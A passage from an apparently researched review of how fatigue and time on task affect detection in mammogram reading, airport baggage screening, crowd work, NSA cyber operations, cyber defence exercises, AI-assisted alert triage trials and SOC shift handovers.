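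This result is weaker evidence against a decline than the size of the trial suggests. Individual readers recalled 6.4% of women in first position in a batch but only 4.6% in fortieth. Reversing the order did not produce more disagreements despite this change, so it could also have failed to reveal a modest fall in detection.

The first reader's results at each position in the batch are more direct evidence. The odds of detecting a cancer at the fortieth case were 0.987 times the odds at the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.05. Reading forty cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the classic laboratory decline has usually happened by then. The detection rate was about 0.85% whether a batch came first in the day for both readers or later for both.

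### Two hours without a break

For their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined consecutive batches into sessions of up to 200 women, treating any gap of at least 20 minutes as a break. At the median pace of 36 seconds per woman, 200 women take two hours. The researchers also had three years of follow-up, which added 2,046 cancers to the 8,761 that screening had detected. (Some of these later cancers probably grew after the screening, so not all of them were misses.)

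Readers became faster and recalled fewer women as a session went on. The mean time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds at the start to 60.6 at the hundredth woman and 55.1 at the two-hundredth. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.69% and then 3.24%. Neither detection nor d′ reliably changed, but the criterion rose.

Breaks partly reversed the change in recall. Readers began the day recalling about 5% of women and resumed at about 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. A defender who escalates more alerts after lunch may similarly need less evidence to escalate an alert, without being any better at recognising attacks.

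The researchers conclude that experts should be free to read for as long as they choose, but their data do not rule out a moderate decline in detection. For every five additional women whose images were read, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to a reduction in the odds of about 8%, with a range from a 21% reduction to a 3% increase.

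Norwegian records do show a loss in performance. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The table gives their modelled detection and false alarm rates, and d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| Position since last break | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
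| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The calculated d′ hardly changes, while the criterion more than doubles. The Norwegian radiologists therefore appear to have missed more cancers mainly because they required more evidence, the same change that the English analysis found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers recall many women with only faint signs of cancer, so becoming stricter mostly removes false alarms at first. By the same reasoning, a defender who normally escalates weak suspicions could become somewhat stricter and miss few additional attacks, but one who already escalates only strong cases would miss more.

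The results may not extend to harder images. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 among readers training on a type of scan with more images per woman than a mammogram. An alert that takes 15 minutes to investigate may be more like one of those scans than like a mammogram.

### Artificial threats in baggage

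Airport screeners look for weapons and explosives in X-ray images of bags. European rules limit them to 20 minutes at a time. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tentatively traces this limit to vigilance research rather than to studies of screeners.

Many airports measure how well screeners detect threats by using software to add stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener reports each threat and gives immediate feedback. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that these images are usually added to 1% to 4% of bags. The added images also make threats more frequent, which should help screeners detect them. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many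 Failures To Detect Threats* describes a video surveillance simulation in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

The largest study of time on task in baggage screening, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), used 642,035 artificial threats shown to 1,482 screeners. Detection fell during sessions of about 20 minutes, and fell faster when screeners had more bags per minute. At an average pace, the study's estimates imply a drop of only about one percentage point over a session. Differences between screeners were much larger. A typical screener detected about 87% of the artificial threats, while one who was a standard deviation below average detected about 80%.

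Buser and colleagues tested longer sessions over four months. They randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or to keep the usual 20, and analysed 22 people in the first group and 19 in the second. Sessions averaged 35 and 21 minutes. The groups detected 85.5% and 85.7% of artificial threats, but with so few people the study could have missed a true difference of about four points. In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when the pace was high, as it was for about 15% of images.

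In a 2016 airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower rates, it held steady. If defenders respond the same way, a burst of alerts late in a shift could cause more misses than time on shift alone would.

None of these airport studies could measure sensitivity, because the equipment did not separate false alarms from justified bag searches. The artificial threats are also imperfect substitutes for real ones. Using data from more than a million insertions of artificial threats, Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score on them predicted whether the screener would catch testers carrying real prohibited items. But screeners caught artificial threats more often than real items, and earlier research had found that about a third of the artificial images looked unrealistic.

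Cyber exercises would also struggle to include enough insertions. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener to distinguish stronger from weaker screeners with acceptable reliability. A defender working three eight-hour days would have to face more than four planted attacks an hour to reach that number, which would leave little time for anything else. Organizers could pool results across the team, but they would then learn little about any one defender.

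### Crowd workers over weeks and months

People who do small paid tasks online can repeat the same task for months. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined about nine million such tasks involving images, focusing on people who had completed at least 100.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
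| Writing questions and answers about images | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster. The median person in the image-description group worked roughly 23 hours in total, so these records cover more working time than any vigilance experiment. However, Hata and colleagues measured time as the share of each worker's total tasks completed so far, so their results could miss a decline that occurred every evening and reversed by morning.

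Workers used less varied wording over time, and a few ended up writing nearly the same sentences about every image. Accuracy scores did not reflect this change because the sentences were true and so counted as correct. An analyst who pastes the same explanation into every closed alert would likewise keep a high accuracy score.

The steady averages also depend on who stayed. In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues told some workers they needed a 96% rating on hidden test questions and showed them their current rating. Of 267 workers, 200 stopped once they fell below the threshold. Those who continued did not noticeably adjust their accuracy to the threshold.

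### Whether the same conditions protect defenders

The most important difference between these jobs and a laboratory vigil is probably control over the pace. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) point out in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* that a laboratory signal usually disappears within a second or so, whereas a screener can stop the belt, so a brief lapse slows the search instead of causing a miss. They cite inspectors who looked for flaws at their own pace for four hours without declining, and weed spotters in aircraft, who could not control the pace and did decline over several hours.

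Like mammogram readers and baggage screeners, SOC analysts and blue teams have some control over their queue, but they don't control a live display or the attacker's progress. The readers and screeners tended to speed up as they worked, whereas people in laboratory vigils usually slow down. If defenders behave like the screeners, investigations that keep getting shorter would be a warning sign, although practice also shortens them.

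Short periods of inspection may help too. Speed and colleagues cite a review that found industrial inspectors often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time. SOC analysts get similar interruptions because they usually switch between tasks, but a blue team gets them only if its leaders or the organisers arrange the work that way.

Expertise offers, at best, partial protection against time-on-task decline. English mammogram readers must examine at least 5,000 women's images a year, and in *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, security officers maintained their performance through a simulated hour of screening, with or without breaks. But *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six laboratory studies of medical image reading, and Backmann and colleagues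 report that sensitivity fell over 60 to 100 chest or bone images, though not over 27 to 50 mammograms. Experts' performance can therefore decline in a laboratory, and the length and type of task may explain part of the contrast with real screening, whether or not Hancock is right that laboratory conditions create the decline. A visiting blue team usually knows the work on its first day but not the network, whereas an experienced SOC analyst knows both.

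Cyber defenders get less feedback than workers in these other monitoring jobs. Baggage screeners learn at once whether they caught an artificial threat, and cancer screening centres review cancers that appear between screening rounds. SOC analysts often get no such feedback. A blue team usually has to wait for the debriefing, unless the organisers reveal results during the exercise, which would change how the team behaves for the rest of it.

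Defenders also have less freedom to stop. Buser and colleagues told the screeners in the longer sessions to finish early if they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and screeners chose to end 129 of 1,170 sessions. On average, they said screening became difficult after about 39 minutes. A SOC analyst can take a break, but this leaves a small shift short-staffed. Blue team members may have even less choice if the exercise runs overnight and nobody can replace them.

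Crowd workers who do badly or grow bored can leave. Over months, a SOC may also lose analysts who cannot tolerate the work, so its experienced staff could be unusually resistant to monotony. This turnover does not remove analysts who tire during a single night. A blue team normally keeps the same members throughout an exercise, including those who tire first.

### Unknown misses and cases that arrive in order

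Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only when the other radiologist flagged it, so their figures leave out cancers that both overlooked. Airports know how many artificial threats screeners miss, but not how many real ones. SOC records also leave out misses that nobody caught, and there may be more of these at night if fewer colleagues are there to notice a mistake.

Comparisons between early and late cases can also mislead when people choose the order of their work. In the Norwegian records, radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions after a break and 3.8 after position 66. Backmann and colleagues think the radiologists first read some suspicious cases that coworkers had pointed out, which left fewer cancers for later. They therefore excluded the first three positions from their models, though some sorting may remain further down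 the list.

SOC analysts sort their work in the same way when they open the most serious alerts first. The mix of attacks may also vary by time of day, as the mix of dangerous work does in accident records, because an intruder can wait until the office is empty.

The English trial avoids part of this problem because software randomly set whether a reader saw each batch forwards or backwards. Women near either end of the list were equally likely to come early or late, although those in the middle stayed in about the same place. In both directions, readers worked faster and called back fewer women as they went along, so differences between the women cannot explain those changes. Follow-up later identified many of the cancers that both readers had missed.

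The software did not assign readers an hour of the day, a number of batches or a schedule of breaks, and the researchers did not measure fatigue. A session reached 200 women only if the reader chose to continue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the pattern held among sessions of similar minimum length, which rules out the explanation that faster, stricter readers did the longest sessions. But the same reader may stop after 40 women on a tired day and continue to 200 on a good one. The steady detection rate therefore comes from experts who chose to continue, while a defender on a fixed shift has to stay at the screen even when tired.

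## Measurements on cyber operators in operations and exercises

Few researchers have measured fatigue in people doing cyber work for several hours or days. The largest set of measurements comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Researchers there asked operators how tired they felt rather than how many threats they caught. The operators' work was closer to a red team's than to that of a security operations center (SOC) analyst.

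### Tiredness before and after an operation

*Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* (Dykstra and Paul, 2018) describes a short form that operators filled in at the start and end of a tactical operation, in which someone at a keyboard tries to achieve a specific effect on a network. This work demands speed and precision, and the risk of detection grows the longer it lasts. At four NSA sites, 126 operators returned 361 forms over periods of three to five weeks. Operations lasted 5.12 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 2 hours.

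The fatigue question came from a scale that the US Air Force developed for pilots. Operators marked one of 20 points between "fully alert, wide awake" and "exhausted, unable to function effectively", with five descriptions in between to help them use the scale consistently. They also rated frustration on a 20-point scale, and gave both ratings before and after the operation. Afterward, they completed the rest of NASA's workload questionnaire, which Greenlee and colleagues gave their volunteers after simulated triage.

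The slides for Paul and Dykstra's conference talk, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, report that operators' average fatigue rose from 6.19 to 9.47 and their average frustration from 6.57 to 9.02. These increases are 16% and 12% of the whole scale, or about half and over a third of the starting levels. The average operator still finished near the description "a little tired, less than fresh", well short of exhaustion.

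The statistical tests treated every form as coming from a different person, although operators returned nearly three each on average, so the results look more certain than they are. In the worst case, all of a person's forms would show the same change, and the effective sample would be about 126. The test statistic would shrink from 13.9 to about 8 for fatigue and from 8.5 to about 5 for frustration. Both would still be far above the usual threshold of 2, so the increases are almost certainly real.

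The test statistic implies that the change in fatigue varied across operations with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, operators finished nearly a quarter of operations no more tired than they began.

The cause of the increase is less clear. Time on task, hours awake and time of day could all have contributed. Anyone who sits at a desk from noon until five may feel more tired at the end, and the researchers had no comparison group doing ordinary work. Dykstra and Paul asked operators when they had arrived at the office and when they last had a day off, but they don't relate fatigue to either answer.

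Paul and Dykstra had reported the same research in 2017 in *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations*, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

### The five-hour threshold

eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations* (2018) reports that operators had about 10% more fatigue and frustration in operations of over five hours than in shorter ones. The slides conclude from this comparison that fatigue and frustration "begin to compound after 5 hours". If true, this would give organisers a good reason to end every shift at the fifth hour.

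A perfectly steady rise would produce the same gap. Fatigue increased by 3.28 points over an average of 5.12 hours, or 0.64 points an hour. If the lengths of operations followed a bell curve, the longer half averaged about 6.7 hours and the shorter half about 3.5. The expected difference is then

0.64 × (6.7 − 3.5) ≈ 2 points

which is 10% of a 20-point scale. For fatigue to compound, the sixth hour would have to add more than the second did, and one rating before an operation and one after it cannot show this. Operators would have to rate themselves several times during the same long operation.

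Operations that overran may also have been the ones that went badly, which would itself cause frustration. An operation's length had correlations of 0.21 and 0.36 with the increases in fatigue and frustration (the slides' layout makes it hard to tell which is which), so it explained only about 4% of the variation in one and 13% in the other.

NSA researchers have since recommended mandatory rest periods for operators, like those for aircrew, based on interviews with ten former operators. *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (Rangarajan, Nobles and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the ten mentioned effects on their sleep, and some still slept badly years after leaving. The experiments on sleep loss support the recommendation, but ten people's recollections of careers that averaged more than eight years cannot show at what hour an operator starts making mistakes.

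### Feeling successful

Operators also gave themselves an average of 14.2 out of 20 for success. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort (−0.01 to −0.03). The correlation with frustration was stronger, at −0.32.

Dykstra and Paul think performance holds up because failure is not an option in this work. On that reading, operators put in whatever effort the job needs and become more fatigued. That may be right, but operators can only rate what they know about. Someone who copies the right file and logs out will feel successful even if an administrator has noticed the intrusion. The form had a box for whether the operator had completed the objective, but the paper reports no results from it, and nobody scored the operations independently.

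The problem is worse for defenders because they don't know about the attacks they missed and may underestimate their own decline, as the volunteers in the sleep-restriction experiment did.

A Norwegian exercise allowed a rare comparison between how well defenders thought they were doing and how much they understood. In *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*, Ask, Knox and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 32 of the 36 military cadets they studied. The cadets investigated a network intrusion from 08:00 to 22:00 for three days. Each evening they rated their team's success and answered questions about the attack, such as how severe it was and how far it had progressed.

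On average, only 23% of the cadets' answers were correct, but the scoring was strict, so an answer of 6 on a seven-point scale counted as wrong if the right answer was 7. Cadets who rated their team's success highly tended to be in teams that understood the attack less well, although this link was statistically reliable in only one of two tests. A team's own opinion of its performance seems a poor substitute for a record of what it detected.

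### Records from exercises that last for days

The Norwegian exercise had 14-hour days and daily measurements that could have shown whether the cadets got worse, but Ask and colleagues averaged each cadet's scores across the three days to compare cadets rather than days. They measured heart activity only once, at rest, two days before the exercise. Their results therefore provide some evidence about which cadets judged themselves accurately but none about how tired they became. *Situational States Influence on Team Workload Demands in Cyber Defense Exercise* also used daily mood ratings, from 13 cadets, and related the variability of each cadet's mood to the demands of teamwork.

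More detailed timings come from Locked Shields, a NATO exercise in which 19 blue teams defended copies of the same systems in 2017. Maennel (2017), in *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, tried to record five moments for each attack: when it began, when it succeeded, and when the blue team detected it, started to respond and resolved it. She tested the method on an attack meant to make an airport fuelling station spill its fuel. Thirteen teams prevented any spill, two stopped the spill partway and four lost all their fuel.

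She published the timeline of one team. Its first spill lasted 3 minutes 39 seconds and its second, later the same morning, 6 minutes 44 seconds. The next day the team stopped spills much faster, and by the end it needed only 7 seconds, although the red team had changed its method. Fatigue could not plausibly offset an improvement that large. But a fuel spill is hard to overlook, so the times mostly reflect how fast the team could respond to an obvious emergency. Its ability to notice a quiet intruder, which is a different skill, might still have declined by the second afternoon.

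The timeline also shows why self-reported detection times are unreliable. The team reported first noticing suspicious activity at 09:00, but one of its members had stopped the first spill at 07:44. Presumably that person fixed the problem and didn't tell whoever was writing the reports. Even the organisers' records differed by three minutes on when the first spill started, with 07:40 in the automatic scoring system and 07:43 in the red team's notes.

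Maennel found that the quality of written reports rose during the exercise in teams that finished high in the ranking and seemed to fall in teams that finished low. She could not publish the scores for confidentiality reasons. The weaker teams may have been tired, but she suggests that they had given up or had not improved their skills. A team that is losing control of its network also has less time to write.

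Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, has collected detailed data in its training exercise Tracer FIRE. In *Measuring Human Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams*, McClain, Silva and colleagues (2015) kept timestamped logs of the programs, keystrokes, mouse clicks and submitted answers of 26 participants. They used the logs to compare the tools that experienced and inexperienced people chose. The same logs could be used to check whether wrong answers became more common as the day went on, though the participants were solving forensic puzzles rather than watching for intruders.

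Physical measurements have been less informative. In *Towards a method for examining the effects of cognitive load*, trainees in a contest between attackers and defenders wore armbands that recorded heat flow and skin conductance. The patterns differed between people even on the same task, and the raw readings did not clearly show how anyone reacted to particular events.

None of these studies reports the share of attacks that defenders caught in each hour of the exercise. Records from Cyber Flag, the US military's annual exercise, or from American collegiate defence competitions might help, if the organisers have kept them and would release them.

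An hourly curve can be drawn from ordinary data. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (2023) proposes standard report forms in which the red team enters when each attack started and the blue team enters when detection started. Software then matches the reports and counts any attack without a match as a miss. A bigger obstacle may be that organisers dismantle an exercise network soon after the event and, as *Sabermetrics for Cyber* points out, the logs are lost unless someone has arranged to save them.

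### How a raw curve can mislead

Even a complete hourly record would be hard to interpret, because organisers want exercises to get harder as they go on. Ask and colleagues report that technical complexity and uncertainty increased every day by design in the exercise they studied. An earlier Norwegian exercise, described in *Self-Regulation and Cognitive Agility in Cyber Operations*, followed a scenario handbook that guided what the organisers sent to the teams. In Tracer FIRE, solving one puzzle unlocks others, so the best participants reach new material soonest.

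Suppose a red team makes 50 attacks on the first day of an exercise, most of them easy to detect, and 50 on the third day, most of them hard to detect.

| | Easy attacks caught | Hard attacks caught | All attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Day 3 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

The blue team improved on both kinds of attack, but its overall detection rate fell by 16 points. Anyone who saw only the last column would probably blame fatigue.

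Learning improves performance during an exercise and can hide a decline. ExtraHop, whose network monitoring software one of the blue teams used at Locked Shields in 2026, describes a new team from Croatia and North Macedonia that at first struggled with systems the attackers had already compromised. According to ExtraHop, the team regained the initiative by the second or third day, as its communication and procedures improved. ExtraHop has an interest in reporting its customers' success, but Maennel's timeline also shows a team that was much faster on the second day.

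Scores can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the defenders' ability. In the Norwegian exercise, cadets could answer the question about the severity of the attack only on the last two days, because the scenario did not include the necessary information until then. They also got very few answers right on the first day, apparently because they spent most of it installing sensors. Their daily scores would therefore probably have risen even if they had been getting steadily more tired.

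At Locked Shields, teams lost points for resetting a compromised machine, and some struggled to repair machines instead. A rule like this could lengthen response times late in an exercise, when more machines have been compromised, even if the defenders are not working more slowly.

The timing of attacks also complicates measurement. The organisers of Locked Shields opened the fuel attack for all 19 teams at 06:59, but a red team member often had to deal with several teams at once. The team in Maennel's timeline came under attack only at 07:35, so measuring from the official opening would have added 36 minutes to its detection time.

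Attackers also tire during long exercises. In the NSA's figures, operators whose work resembles a red team's felt noticeably more tired after about five hours. A tired red team may make more noise or try fewer things, which would make detection easier while the defenders are also tiring. A steady detection rate on the second night could therefore mean that both sides had become worse. An AI attacker would not tire in this way, so the same defenders might appear to decline faster against it than against people.

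### Two trials of AI assistance

Defenders increasingly work with AI systems that investigate alerts before a person sees them, and sellers sometimes present these systems as a remedy for fatigue. The main evidence for this claim is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It concludes that analysts with AI kept their investigations complete and detailed "even under fatigue". The study used a system from Dropzone AI, an association member that supported the project. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the association's own analysts interpreted the data and that the company did not influence the findings.

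According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 148 security staff to work with Dropzone AI's system or with ordinary tools. Everyone investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud and the other about a series of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The table gives Dropzone AI's figures.

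| | Alert 1, ordinary tools | Alert 1, with AI | Alert 2, ordinary tools | Alert 2, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 105 min | 58 min | 78 min | 30 min |
| Accuracy | 68% | 97% | 63% | 85% |

(Virtualization Review puts the accuracy of the group without AI much higher, at 86% and 81%. The association's headline claim of 22% to 29% higher accuracy fits Dropzone's figures, if it means percentage points.)

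The claim about fatigue is based on how results changed from the first alert to the second. The researchers scored completeness by checking each investigation for seven key steps. Completeness fell by 29% in the group without AI and by 16% in the group with it. The group without AI also wrote reports that were 20% to 27% shorter for the second alert, while the other group's reports stayed about the same length.

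However, the two alerts were different, and the second may have had steps that people were more likely to leave out. To separate fatigue from the difference between alerts, the researchers would have needed to give half the participants the alerts in the opposite order, and there is no mention of this in the published summaries. Accuracy also fell more in the group with AI, by 12 points compared with 5 in the group without, and this holds for both versions of the accuracy figures. The fall in completeness therefore doesn't prove that AI protects against fatigue.

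Analysts without AI had also been investigating for longer when they opened the second alert, an average of 105 minutes compared with 58 for those with AI. If tiredness did play a part, the AI may have helped just by shortening the work. An analyst at a busy centre would lose that benefit, because the next alert would arrive as soon as the last one was finished.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, despite the large difference in accuracy. The same mismatch between confidence and accuracy appears in the NSA and Norwegian data.

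The second trial involved more decisions and has a cleaner design. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft system that sorts emails employees reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the system. He recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company, gave each 25 real emails to classify as malicious or not, and paid bonuses for speed and accuracy.

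A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order without any AI. Another 56 saw the AI system's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it classified as malicious came first in the queue. The remaining 59 got the same order but no verdicts, and did not know that an AI had arranged the queue.

The system had made no mistakes on the original set of emails, so Bono added two mistakes to each queue to measure whether analysts would notice them. He had the system label one malicious email as safe and one harmless email as malicious, each with a plausible false explanation.

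His main result is that analysts with the system found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of the gain came from not having to read emails that the system labelled safe. When analysts did read those emails, they often accepted the system's wrong labels. They missed 46% of the malicious emails labelled safe, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of email.

The table gives two measures from signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), which show what kind of change this was. Both were calculated from each group's rates, and the table covers only the emails that the system labelled safe.

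| Analysts | Malicious emails reported | Harmless emails reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| With the AI's verdict | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |

Sensitivity was only slightly lower with the verdicts, but the criterion rose a great deal, so a "safe" label apparently made analysts demand much more evidence before they called an email malicious. The calculation is rough because each analyst saw only one malicious email with the wrong label. Queue order may also have contributed, since analysts with the system always saw that email after the ones at the front. Results from the group with the same order but no verdicts could show whether it did, but Bono leaves that group out of the breakdown of accuracy by verdict.

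Mammogram readers also demanded more evidence before flagging a scan as a session went on, while their sensitivity barely changed. If fatigue and a "safe" label both make analysts demand more evidence, the two effects could add up. Nobody has tested this combination.

Bono did not report whether accuracy changed from the first email to the last. The whole queue took about 50 minutes with the system and 57 without. (The paper gives the times in seconds, but an average of about two seconds per email is not credible for people opening folders of evidence. At about two minutes each, 25 emails would take 50 minutes.) The control group's data would still be worth analysing because its emails came in random order, so neither difficulty nor the number of attacks would differ systematically between the start and the end. The 52 analysts judged 260 malicious emails between them, so comparing the first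 and second halves would probably reveal a 15-percentage-point drop in accuracy but could easily miss a 5-point drop.

### Checking a conclusion instead of finding a signal

An analyst with AI gets a finished case and has to decide whether its conclusion is right, instead of searching through harmless events for a suspicious one. Doctoral researcher Raghvendra Singh interviewed 32 security professionals about this change. According to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, an article that AI wrote and the school's staff edited, the professionals had fewer alerts to sort but spent more effort on dense explanations, confidence scores and trails of evidence. Singh calls this "explanation load".

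The exchange could benefit someone short of sleep. Sleep loss impairs simple attention more than reasoning, at least in short tests, and a written case stays on the screen when attention lapses. The AI also gathers evidence that a tired person might not have bothered to look up, which may be why completeness held up better with AI in the Dropzone study.

Agreeing with a finished case is easier than disagreeing. To disagree, an analyst has to open the underlying logs, think of another explanation and justify it to colleagues. Singh's interviewees described second opinions, dual approvals and formal documentation when they overrode the AI. These safeguards make sense, but they also give an analyst working at four in the morning a reason to click "accept". An observer can't tell whether an analyst who accepts has checked the evidence or has stopped checking.

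Reviewing cases can also become a vigilance task again, in which analysts watch for the AI's rare mistakes. In Microsoft's trial, one in 20 "safe" verdicts was wrong, and Bono had told the analysts roughly how often to expect this. Both trials tested products from 2025, and newer systems probably make fewer mistakes. Analysts may then be more likely to miss each remaining mistake, as people are with phishing emails when those are rare.

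Trust in AI may also change during an exercise. Singh found that it rises after visible successes and falls after errors. A blue team whose AI system performs well on the first day may check the system's verdicts less on the second, and the resulting misses would look like fatigue.

The effect of analysts' fatigue also depends on which cases reach them. Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it considers safe without showing them to analysts. If it flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, as in Bono's trial, together they catch about 70%. If fatigue reduced the analysts' confirmation rate to 75%, the total would fall to 60%. The 20% that the system failed to flag would get through however alert the analysts were.

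## Studies of shift handovers and thinly staffed hours

A shift handover can raise or lower a team's chance of detecting an intrusion, because it replaces a tired analyst with a rested one who doesn't know what the tired one had begun to suspect. The laboratory experiments on cyber tasks cannot show which effect is larger, because their sessions last an hour or less and include no handover.

Suppose an analyst works from 07:00 to 19:00. At 18:40 she sees that a service account, a login used by software rather than a person, has signed in to a server it has never used before. She decides that a software update that afternoon probably explains it and closes the alert. She writes "odd, look again if it recurs" in her own notes but doesn't mention it at the handover. At 02:10 the same account copies a large folder between two internal machines. On its own this looks like a backup, so the night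 analyst closes that alert too. Each decision is reasonable given what that person knew, but someone who had seen both events would probably have investigated.

The same handover could have helped. After nearly 12 hours, the day analyst wants the update to be the explanation. A colleague who has just arrived might ask whether the update touched that server, but only if she brings it up.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Assume that each event alone lets a fresh analyst tell attacks from harmless activity with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, that the two clues are independent, and that the team raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless pairs of events. Two fresh analysts who judge one event each, without talking, would catch about 31% of such attacks. One analyst who weighs both events together has a sensitivity of

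d′ = √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

and would catch about 41%. If the day analyst stayed on through the night, she would remember the first event but judge the second one less well. Her sensitivity to the second event would have to drop from 1 to about 0.57 before she did as badly as the two fresh analysts who didn't talk. That is a loss of 43%, about twice the typical loss that Swets found in laboratory vigils, although a night without sleep might cost more than a vigil does.

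This calculation covers only attacks that leave clues both before and after the shift change. If an attack begins after the handover, the outgoing shift has no clues to pass on, so a rested replacement only helps.

### What responders say about their own handovers

Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026), in *Passing the Baton*, interviewed six incident responders for an hour each. Three were in the United Kingdom and the others in Morocco, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia. Five worked for companies that provide security services to others. The interviewers mainly wanted opinions on two draft guidelines. One was a checklist of 22 questions, adapted from the Australian government's advice on reporting incidents, which staff would tick off to confirm they had covered everything. The other was a longer form, based on templates from production plants, in which staff would record the information itself.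 Five of the six preferred the form. The sixth, the only one from an internal team, preferred the checklist because most of the details would already be in the ticketing system, where analysts keep a running record of each case.

The warning about the service account could still have been lost with either draft, because both are organised around incidents the team already knows about. The form does ask for every detection during the shift, but a centre with hundreds of alerts a day can hardly list each one it closed.

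Several of the responders' remarks fit the invented case closely. One said that some new analysts write down everything that happened, while others leave out events because nothing interesting came of them. Another said their team's handovers mostly point to tickets, which keeps the details in one place. But a closed ticket that the handover doesn't mention is easy to overlook. The responders who trained new staff described no formal instruction in handovers. New analysts learned by watching senior colleagues and getting comments on their own notes.

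The interviews also connect handovers with fatigue. One responder said that overworked analysts want to go home and rush the handover. Another said that an entry written at 09:00 may be out of date by 09:30, and that nobody remembers everything from a 12-hour shift. If they are right, the day shift's tiredness could cause the night shift to miss something, and an organiser comparing the two shifts would wrongly blame the night shift.

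Handover reports also pile up during long incidents. After three days and nights of 12-hour shifts, a newcomer has about six to read, and one responder said that colleagues begin to ignore the older ones. Kent and colleagues cite an average downtime of 3.4 weeks after a ransomware attack in 2024, which would produce nearly 50 reports at two handovers a day.

Remote work removes some chances to ask questions. One responder who worked from home handed over in writing because talking at 07:00 might wake the household. This may be common, since 73% of organisations in Crowley's 2025 survey let SOC staff work remotely at least some of the time.

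One team had already staggered its shifts so that some incoming staff worked alongside outgoing staff for a while, and another had already let analysts write the handover during the day instead of at the end. A responder also suggested an entry that would stay in every handover until someone removed it. Such an entry would have shown the night analyst the unusual login, if the day analyst had thought it worth entering.

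These are the impressions of six people. None came from an organisation whose handovers had badly failed, and none had worked in a "follow-the-sun" arrangement, in which teams in different time zones pass work to each other so that everyone works in their own daytime. Kent and colleagues did not measure missed intrusions or test whether either guideline improved a handover.

The other work on SOC handovers takes most of its evidence from other fields. Fausett and Keebler (2022), in *Shift Happens*, looked at healthcare, nuclear power, railways and space shuttle mission control for lessons that SOCs could use. By Kent and colleagues' account, they concluded that a checklist or toolkit may be a good way to standardise handovers. Brennan, Fausett and Lazzara (2026), in *Insights and Recommendations for Improving Handoff Processes in Cybersecurity Operations Centers*, take a similar approach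 in a handbook chapter, adding case studies and a mnemonic, and note how little research exists. Neither work appears to have counted missed intrusions either. The cyber literature therefore contains plausible accounts of how a warning gets lost, but no estimate of how often this happens.

A team that receives a warning may not act on it. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2013 data theft from the American retailer Target, in which a subsidiary's SOC detected the problem and reported it to the main SOC, which for unknown reasons took no further action. This warning passed between two centres rather than two shifts, and fatigue may have had nothing to do with the failure to act. But someone who receives an alert without the reasoning behind it has little basis for deciding what to do, and Kent's responders particularly valued the parts of the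 form that explained why somebody had made a decision.

### Evidence from mission control and hospitals

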